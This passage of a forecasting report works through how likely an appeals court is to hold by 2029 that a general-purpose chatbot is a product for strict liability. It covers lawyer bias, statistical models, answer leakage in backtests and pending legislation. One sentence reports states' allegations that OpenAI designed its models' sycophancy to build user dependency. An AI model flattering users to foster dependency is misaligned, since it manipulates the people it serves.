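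Commentators like these haven't seen the evidence in discovery. Lawyers in the case have, but they represent one side. In a 2010 study by the psychologist Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues, American lawyers with trials approaching named the minimum outcome that would satisfy them and said how confident they were of getting it. The lawyers were overconfident overall, and more experienced lawyers were no better.

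In 2008, Randall Kiser and colleagues compared verdicts with the last offers each side had refused. Plaintiffs did worse than the rejected offer more often than defendants did, but the defendants' mistakes cost far more. For example, a plaintiff who refuses $200,000 and wins nothing has given up $200,000, while a defendant who refuses to pay $200,000 and then loses a $4 million verdict is $3.8 million worse off. Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement in *Benavides* and then lost $243 million, so if that verdict stands, the refusal cost it $183 million.

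Kiser's cases all went to trial after negotiations failed. Lawyers who judged their cases well were more likely to settle and so be left out of the sample, so lawyers in general probably misjudge less often than the ones he studied.

Even impartial experts are only moderately accurate at predicting routine disputes. In *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), two doctoral students specializing in British employment law read the facts and claims in employment tribunal cases and picked the most likely outcome. They averaged between 0.67 and 0.69 on four measures of accuracy, where 1 is perfect. Employment law has thousands of past decisions to learn from, far more than the handful of trial-court opinions available to a lawyer predicting whether a court will treat a chatbot as a product.

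### Statistical models

In the best-known contest between a model and lawyers, Theodore Ruger and colleagues had a statistical model and a panel of legal experts predict US Supreme Court decisions for the term that began in 2002, before the Court made them. The model got more right. It used a few facts about each case, such as which appeals court it came from and whether that court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and did not take the legal arguments into account.

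This worked because the same nine justices had sat together for years and left a long record of votes. A similar model could help an insurer estimate how a particular appeals court treats injury plaintiffs. It couldn't learn how judges treat chatbot cases, because there are no votes to learn from.

Newer models try to find the reference class automatically. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) uses 102,721 civil cases and 835,190 filings and orders from US state and federal courts. A language model turns the text of the filings into a form that a computer can compare, which makes it possible to find the earlier cases most like each new one and see how they ended. A careful lawyer does the same from memory, with far fewer cases. The paper updates its estimates as new filings arrive and tests them on later cases.

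The method should be most useful for forecasting whether and when a court will decide, which is the part of the forecast Ana and Ben disagreed about. Chatbot suits settle, stall and get dismissed for many of the same reasons as other suits against large companies. The direction of a ruling on a new question is harder to forecast, because the closest earlier cases may resemble a chatbot suit in wording but not in the point of law.

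### When the test contains the answer

Many published tests of AI as a legal forecaster overstate its skill. The safest way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that haven't happened and wait, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out. Waiting for courts takes years, so researchers usually test models on cases that are already over (backtesting), which works only if the model can't find out how the cases ended.

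Court decisions are a poor source for testing models that predict judgments because judges write them after making up their minds. A judge rejecting a claim tends to describe the facts in a way that supports that outcome, and a model can learn to detect the slant. According to *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), a study of British employment cases, most research on predicting judgments relies on such texts. It cites work on the European Court of Human Rights in which models performed worse when trained on documents that predate the judgment.

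Search engines leak answers too, even when the researcher restricts them to older pages. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a search for "jan 6", limited to results from before 2020, that returned an explanation of how the Electoral College works. Before the attack on the US Capitol in 2021, few people would have connected that date with the Electoral College.

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) measures this leakage on forecasting questions about many subjects. Google's date filter let through at least one page with important later information for 71% of 393 questions, and for 41% a page gave the answer outright. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse. A model's Brier score was 0.24 when it forecast from documents without leaks and 0.10 when the documents strongly hinted at the answer or revealed it. Someone who answers 50% to every question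 scores 0.25, so nearly all of the model's apparent skill came from the leaks. The experiment predates the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better, but the same flaw would inflate their scores.

A model may also draw on an outcome in its training data. Telling it to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't work, because models can't reliably identify when they learned something. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes breaking a forecast's reasoning into separate claims, tracing each to a dated source and discarding any that fail the check. In its experiments, neither restricting the search nor supervising the claims was enough alone, and a system needed both to limit leaks and stay accurate.

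The choice of test questions can also reveal part of the answer. Someone writing questions in December 2026 might ask how the Third Circuit ruled in *Thomson Reuters*, but not how an appeals court ruled in *Garcia*, because that case settled first. Since every case on such a test reached a ruling, a model doesn't have to predict whether a case will reach one, which is often the hardest part. If companies with many pending suits settle the ones they expect to lose, the test will also contain too many company wins, and the score of a model that always predicts a company win will overstate its skill.

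### How much weight to give each

A market price deserves the most weight in the last days of a heavily traded trial, and then only for estimating who will win. A forecaster can check how much money has been traded since the last important event in the case. As of June, almost none had been traded on the *Times* contract. If her own estimate of a finding against OpenAI was 50% and she gave the market's 57% a weight of 10%, she would move to 50.7%, which is about as much change as $1,250 of trading justifies. A price should not change her estimate of whether chatbots are products unless the contract is on that question.

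On questions of doctrine, lawyers who have read the older cases deserve more weight than traders, but their estimates should be discounted for their clients' interests. One crude correction is to move a lawyer's estimate halfway toward the base rate. If a plaintiff's lawyer gives a claim an 80% chance and similar claims succeed 40% of the time, the forecaster would use 60%. Statements that go against a lawyer's own side need less of a discount. The Copyright Alliance weakened its own argument when it acknowledged in 2025 that Ross's technology differed from generative AI, so that acknowledgment is better evidence than either group's headline about the appeal.

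Forecasters should give statistical models most of the weight on settlement rates, the length of appeals and routine motions, where the models have thousands of similar cases. For a legal question that no appellate court has answered, a model's estimate is a base rate from loosely related cases, and forecasters should treat it as a starting point.

A language model's forecast probably deserves about as much weight as a well-read outsider's until someone builds a record of predictions made in advance. Judges decide large numbers of ordinary motions to dismiss every month, so a forecaster who recorded several models' predictions before each ruling could score a few hundred of them within a year, probably before any appellate court decides whether a chatbot is a product.

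## A worked forecast on chatbots and product liability

An insurer that covers chatbot companies might ask this question:

> Will a federal appeals court or a state supreme court hold, by December 31, 2029, that a general-purpose chatbot can be a product for strict liability?

About 23% is a reasonable answer. It is the product of a 46% chance that such a court decides the point in time, a 55% chance that it then says yes, and a 90% chance that no statute makes the question moot first. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured any of them for chatbots. A reader who disagrees with the 23% can identify the input they dispute.

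The wording differs from Ana's question. Rulings by a state's intermediate appeals courts don't count, even though a published one in California binds every trial judge in the state. "General-purpose" excludes companion apps like Character.AI. "Can be" is easier to satisfy than "is", so an appeals court ruling that revives a dismissed suit because the law allows a chatbot to be a product would count. A federal court's prediction of state law counts too. Otherwise Ana's fine print applies, including the rule that an opinion that only applies a chatbot statute does not count.

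### Will a court decide in time?

The forecaster counts groups of linked suits instead of individual filings. Four groups already exist: the coordinated suits in San Francisco's state court, the federal suits against OpenAI in California, the Florida State University shooting suits, and the suits against Google over Gemini. She allows for eight more groups from future suits elsewhere, mostly filed by the end of 2027, because later suits are very unlikely to reach a high enough court by the deadline.

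She then estimates the chance that a group produces a qualifying decision, yes or no. Each line assumes the ones above it.

| Condition | Chance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The group doesn't settle | 33% | About two-thirds of federal civil suits settle |
| A trial judge rules early enough for an appeal | 50% | *Thomson Reuters* took almost five years to reach the ruling that went to the Third Circuit |
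| A high enough court decides the appeal by the deadline | 60% | Only 7% of state trials led to a concluded appeal, but few had stakes this large |
| The court reaches the product question | 50% | OpenAI also argues that it owed no duty, which could end a suit first |

Multiplied together, these come to 5%. The chance that at least one of twelve independent groups produces a decision is

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹² = 46%

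The 60% is probably the weakest of the four estimates, because the company might settle after a loss instead of appealing. The total falls to 22% if each group's chance is 2% and rises to 72% if it is 10%.

Treating 100 filings as independent, each with a 5% chance, would wrongly give a combined chance of 99%. For example, Bernard and Hendrix counted 13 complaints filed against OpenAI over two days in October 2026. Only the four injury suits from Tech Justice Law are likely to raise the product question, and at least three of those should join the San Francisco proceeding. The 13 complaints therefore added at most one new group of related cases.

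Even the twelve groups are not fully independent, because any mistake the forecaster has made about appeals affects all of them. Suppose the chance of a decision is the same for every group and is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. The average is still 5%, but the chance of at least one decision falls from 46% to 40%. She keeps 46% for simplicity, though she knows it is a little high.

### Which way would the court rule?

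The forecaster gave a product-friendly rule a 40% chance before Judge Conway's order in *Garcia* and a 63% chance after that case settled. Her 40% already accounted for the older cases about records and games and for Judge Kuhl's 2023 ruling that social media platforms are not products.

The 63% applies to the general direction of appellate courts. Because of selection, the first case to reach an appellate court will probably be better than average for the developer. Selection lowered the accusers' success rate by eight or nine points in the malpractice claims and the medieval trials, and subtracting eight points here gives 55%. The adjustment is rough because those figures concern verdicts rather than legal rules, but its direction is probably right.

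In their October complaints, the states argue that OpenAI meant its models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to build dependency. This is similar to the accusation against the companion app, whose human mannerisms were part of the design that Conway discussed, so a general-purpose chatbot may not be harder to treat as a product.

Using Ana's 75% would raise the final forecast from 23% to 31%. She and this forecaster disagree mostly about how much weight the older media cases deserve, and more evidence about appeals in general won't resolve that.

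### Could a statute come first?

Legislators can answer a legal question before the courts do, sometimes in response to a ruling that binds no other court. In May 1995 a New York trial judge held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a defamatory post about the brokerage Stratton Oakmont because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Less than nine months later Congress passed Section 230, and the accompanying report said Congress meant to overrule the decision.

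Gun makers waited longer for protection. Cities began suing them in 1998 over the costs of shootings, and a bill to shield the industry failed in the Senate in 2004. In October 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most suits against gun makers and dealers over crimes committed with their products and required courts to dismiss those already pending.

A rough base rate has to include the industries that got no such law.

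| Suits against | Years counted | Federal shield |
|---|---|---|
| Online services, over users' posts | 5, to 1996 | Yes |
| Gun makers | 7, to 2005 | Yes |
| Tobacco companies | 44, to 1998 | Partial, since the labeling law barred many warning claims |
| Opioid companies | 12 | No |
| Social media companies | 4 | No new one |
| Makers of driver-assistance systems | 7 | No |

Two shields in 79 years is about 2.5% a year, or 7% over three years. Counting tobacco's partial shield as a third raises the three-year figure to 11%. The list contains only well-known waves, and a shield is one reason people remember a wave, so the true rate is probably lower. But Congress is giving AI far more attention than it usually gives a new industry. The forecaster settles on 10%.

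#### Proposals in Congress

The House of Representatives has already voted once to override state AI laws. In May 2025 it passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, by 215 votes to 214, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The Senate removed the ban that July by 99 votes to 1.

Whether such a ban would end injury suits depends on what "regulating" means. An analysis published by the Senate Commerce Committee argued that it would block wrongful-death and product liability cases, because the Supreme Court has treated such claims as a form of regulation. Lawyers for a chatbot company would surely make the same argument.

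President Trump then tried to override state AI laws with an executive order in December 2025. Jung (2026) describes this and other attempts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, and thinks that overriding those laws will take a bipartisan compromise in Congress. An executive order can't abolish a state's injury law, and in a Bloomberg Government opinion piece, *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), the attorney Lena Kempe expected courts to keep shaping AI liability despite the order.

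The bipartisan proposals of 2026 are narrower. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would override any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, but not generally applicable laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) expects courts to look at what a state law does as well as what it is called, so some child-safety rules for chatbots might be overridden.

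Strict liability is an old rule that covers every kind of product, so it would probably survive such an override. A state statute declaring chatbots to be products might not, because it singles them out. The draft could therefore have stopped a legislature from declaring chatbots to be products while leaving judges free to rule that they are.

The bill that followed, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower still. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on July 23, promising a uniform national standard (Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose, audit or report catastrophic risks. It would preserve generally applicable laws and laws protecting minors (Lori Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). As written, it would not affect product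 liability.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists referral to House committees as the bill's last action. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19, with the full text to follow. A forecaster should read the section on state laws when that text appears. If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

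Senate negotiators were working on their own bill. They wanted it to require developers to design against catastrophic risks and to override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Nobody had published a text, so the scope of the override was unknown. The talks had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

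Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan push by senators to hold the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. A federal law to that effect could leave open whether chatbots count as products.

#### State and European laws

State legislatures have moved much faster than Congress. Five states passed chatbot laws in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) adds Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington to the list. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in 2026.

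Most of these laws set rules for chatbots without saying whether a chatbot is a product. Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect* explains that California's law lets users sue an operator. Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* says that another California law has, since January 2026, barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm on its own. Both laws help plaintiffs, but neither resolves the insurer's question.

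A few bills would answer it directly:

- In New Jersey, Assembly Bill A5607 would expressly open chatbots to product liability claims. A committee approved it on October 19, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. EPIC helped write the model for the bill.
- In Illinois, the Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026) would deem chatbots products and make providers liable for injuries however careful they had been. A legislator introduced it in February.
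- In Maryland, LegiList's *Consumer Protection and Product Liability* (2026) shows a bill that would have treated chatbots as products in certain suits. It died in April, according to Ungovr, which tracks state law.

MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* lists New York among the states that have considered similar bills.

If New Jersey passes its bill, courts there will apply the statute, and their opinions won't count. That removes at most one group, so it belongs in the first step, not in the 10%. With eleven groups instead of twelve, the chance of a decision falls from 46% to 43%, and the forecast falls from 23% to 21%. The insurer's risk in New Jersey, however, would rise sharply.

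The European Union has already passed a new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI systems, in products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Under the directive's preamble, information is not a product, so European courts will face a distinction much like Conway's between an app and its content. American courts don't have to follow the directive, and the forecaster gives it no weight in the 10%.

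### The number, and how far to trust it

The forecast is 0.46 × 0.55 × 0.90, or about 23%. The table keeps the 90% fixed and varies the other two inputs.

| Chance that each group produces a decision | 40% chance of a yes | 55% chance of a yes | 75% chance of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 11% | 15% |
| 5% | 17% | 23% | 31% |
| 10% | 26% | 36% | 48% |

All nine answers are below 50%, so the forecaster can be fairly confident that the question will resolve No, but not that the figure is 23% rather than 15% or 35%. Doubling the chance of a statute to 20% would lower the forecast only from 23% to 20%, so an afternoon researching how often appeals reach new questions would help more than one reading draft bills.

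An insurer writing a policy that runs past 2029 needs a separate forecast of what Congress would do if the industry lost. If an appeals court says yes in 2028 and Congress shields the industry in 2029, the question still resolves Yes, but the liability may be gone. Congress's response to *Stratton Oakmont* suggests that it can act quickly.

### Three invented events

Suppose the following happens in 2027, and the forecaster changes her estimates each time. Each row starts from the one above it.

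| Date | Event | Court decides in time | Says yes if it decides | No statute first | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 5, 2026 | Starting forecast | 46% | 55% | 90% | 23% |
| March 2027 | A confidential settlement ends one group | 43% | 55% | 90% | 21% |
| July 2027 | A judge refuses to dismiss a suit in another group | 43% | 58% | 90% | 22% |
| November 2027 | An appellate judge dissents | 39% | 64% | 90% | 23% |
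| December 31, 2027 | No qualifying ruling in a year | 36% | 64% | 93% | 21% |

In March, OpenAI settles every suit in one group on secret terms, leaving eleven groups. The settlement might mean that the company feared losing, which would raise the 55%. It also removes a case that might have produced a yes, which would lower the 55% for the remaining cases. She can't tell which effect is larger, so she leaves the figure at 55%.

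In July, a federal judge refuses to dismiss an injury suit and leaves the product question for later. Ana's likelihood ratio for such a ruling is 40 to 35, which raises the forecast from 55% to 58%. But the refusal delays any appeal, so she cuts that group's chance of producing a decision from 5% to 4%.

A dismissal on the ground that ChatGPT is not a product would have had the opposite effect. The plaintiff could have appealed at once, which might have raised the group's chance to 40% and the chance of a decision from any group to 64%. Ana's ratio for such a ruling would have lowered the chance of a yes to 29%. The forecast would have fallen to 17%, a smaller drop than the headlines would suggest.

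In November, a federal appeals court rules two to one that OpenAI owed no duty to the victim of a user's crime. The majority doesn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product. The dissenting judge writes that it is, but a dissent is not a holding, so the question stays open, and the forecaster no longer expects this group of cases to answer it. She thinks a dissent like this would appear 25% of the time if the first appellate answer will be yes and 20% if it will be no, so she raises her probability of a yes from 58% to 64%. She doesn't change her estimates for the other groups because the majority's reasoning doesn't cover users who are injured themselves.

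In the last row, she adjusts only for the passing of time. Appeals are slow, so she had placed little of each group's probability in 2027, and she lowers most groups from 5% to 4.5%. The chance of a statute falls to 7% because Congress has only two years left to pass one.

The forecast stayed between 21% and 23%, even though its parts moved by as much as ten points. A log of only the final figure would make it look as if she had ignored the news.

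### Scoring and auditing the log

Each entry should give the date, the fact, the court document that proves it, the ground of any ruling, the old and new values of each input, and the ratio behind the change. The forecaster should write the entry before reading commentary on the event.

If no qualifying court has said yes by the end of 2029, the starting forecast's Brier score is 0.05. If one has, it is 0.59. Each later forecast gets its own score, and the usual method is to average the scores, weighted by the number of days each forecast stood. She should also score the component probabilities. Her 46% chance that a court decides scores 0.21 if none does and 0.29 if one does. The 55% can be scored only if a court decides.

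She also needs similar logs on immunity, free speech, defamation and the duty to prevent a suicide, because courts may decide some of those questions sooner.

Double counting, or using the same evidence more than once, can usually be seen in the log. Suppose that after the March settlement she had cut the number of groups to eleven and also lowered each remaining group's chance from 5% to 4% because companies tend to settle. The 5% was already based on the assumption that two-thirds of groups settle, so the second cut would have counted that tendency twice and made the forecast 18% instead of 21%.

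A forecaster can also count the same evidence twice. Ana already knew about *Garcia* when she chose her 75%. If in 2027 a judge cites Conway's order in that case and Ana treats the order as a new ruling, using the earlier forecaster's ratio of 45 to 20, she will raise her forecast from 75% to 87%. An auditor can catch this by listing the rulings behind each starting estimate and checking whether any of them reappears in a later entry. The log should also record which opinions each judge cited, so that Ana can discount rulings that rely on earlier ones.

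A forecaster can also test for double counting using only the numbers. If she uses each piece of evidence once and weighs it correctly, her next forecast should on average equal her current one. The squares of all her changes, from the first forecast *p* to the final 0 or 1, should therefore add up on average to *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.18 for a first forecast of 23%. If her totals are well above *p*(1 − *p*) across many questions, her forecasts swing too much, and double counting is a common cause.

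The first of the seven prices listed earlier for Musk's suit was 67.3%, so the expected total of the squared changes is 0.22. The actual total, including the final fall to zero, is 0.23. That doesn't suggest overreaction, though the total for a single case could easily have been far from the average in either direction.

The forecaster can check her inputs at the end of 2027, without waiting until 2029, by counting how many groups of product claims exist and how many have settled. If only two of the eight extra groups she expected have appeared, her original calculation should have used six groups instead of twelve. The chance of a decision would then have been 26%, and the forecast 13%.
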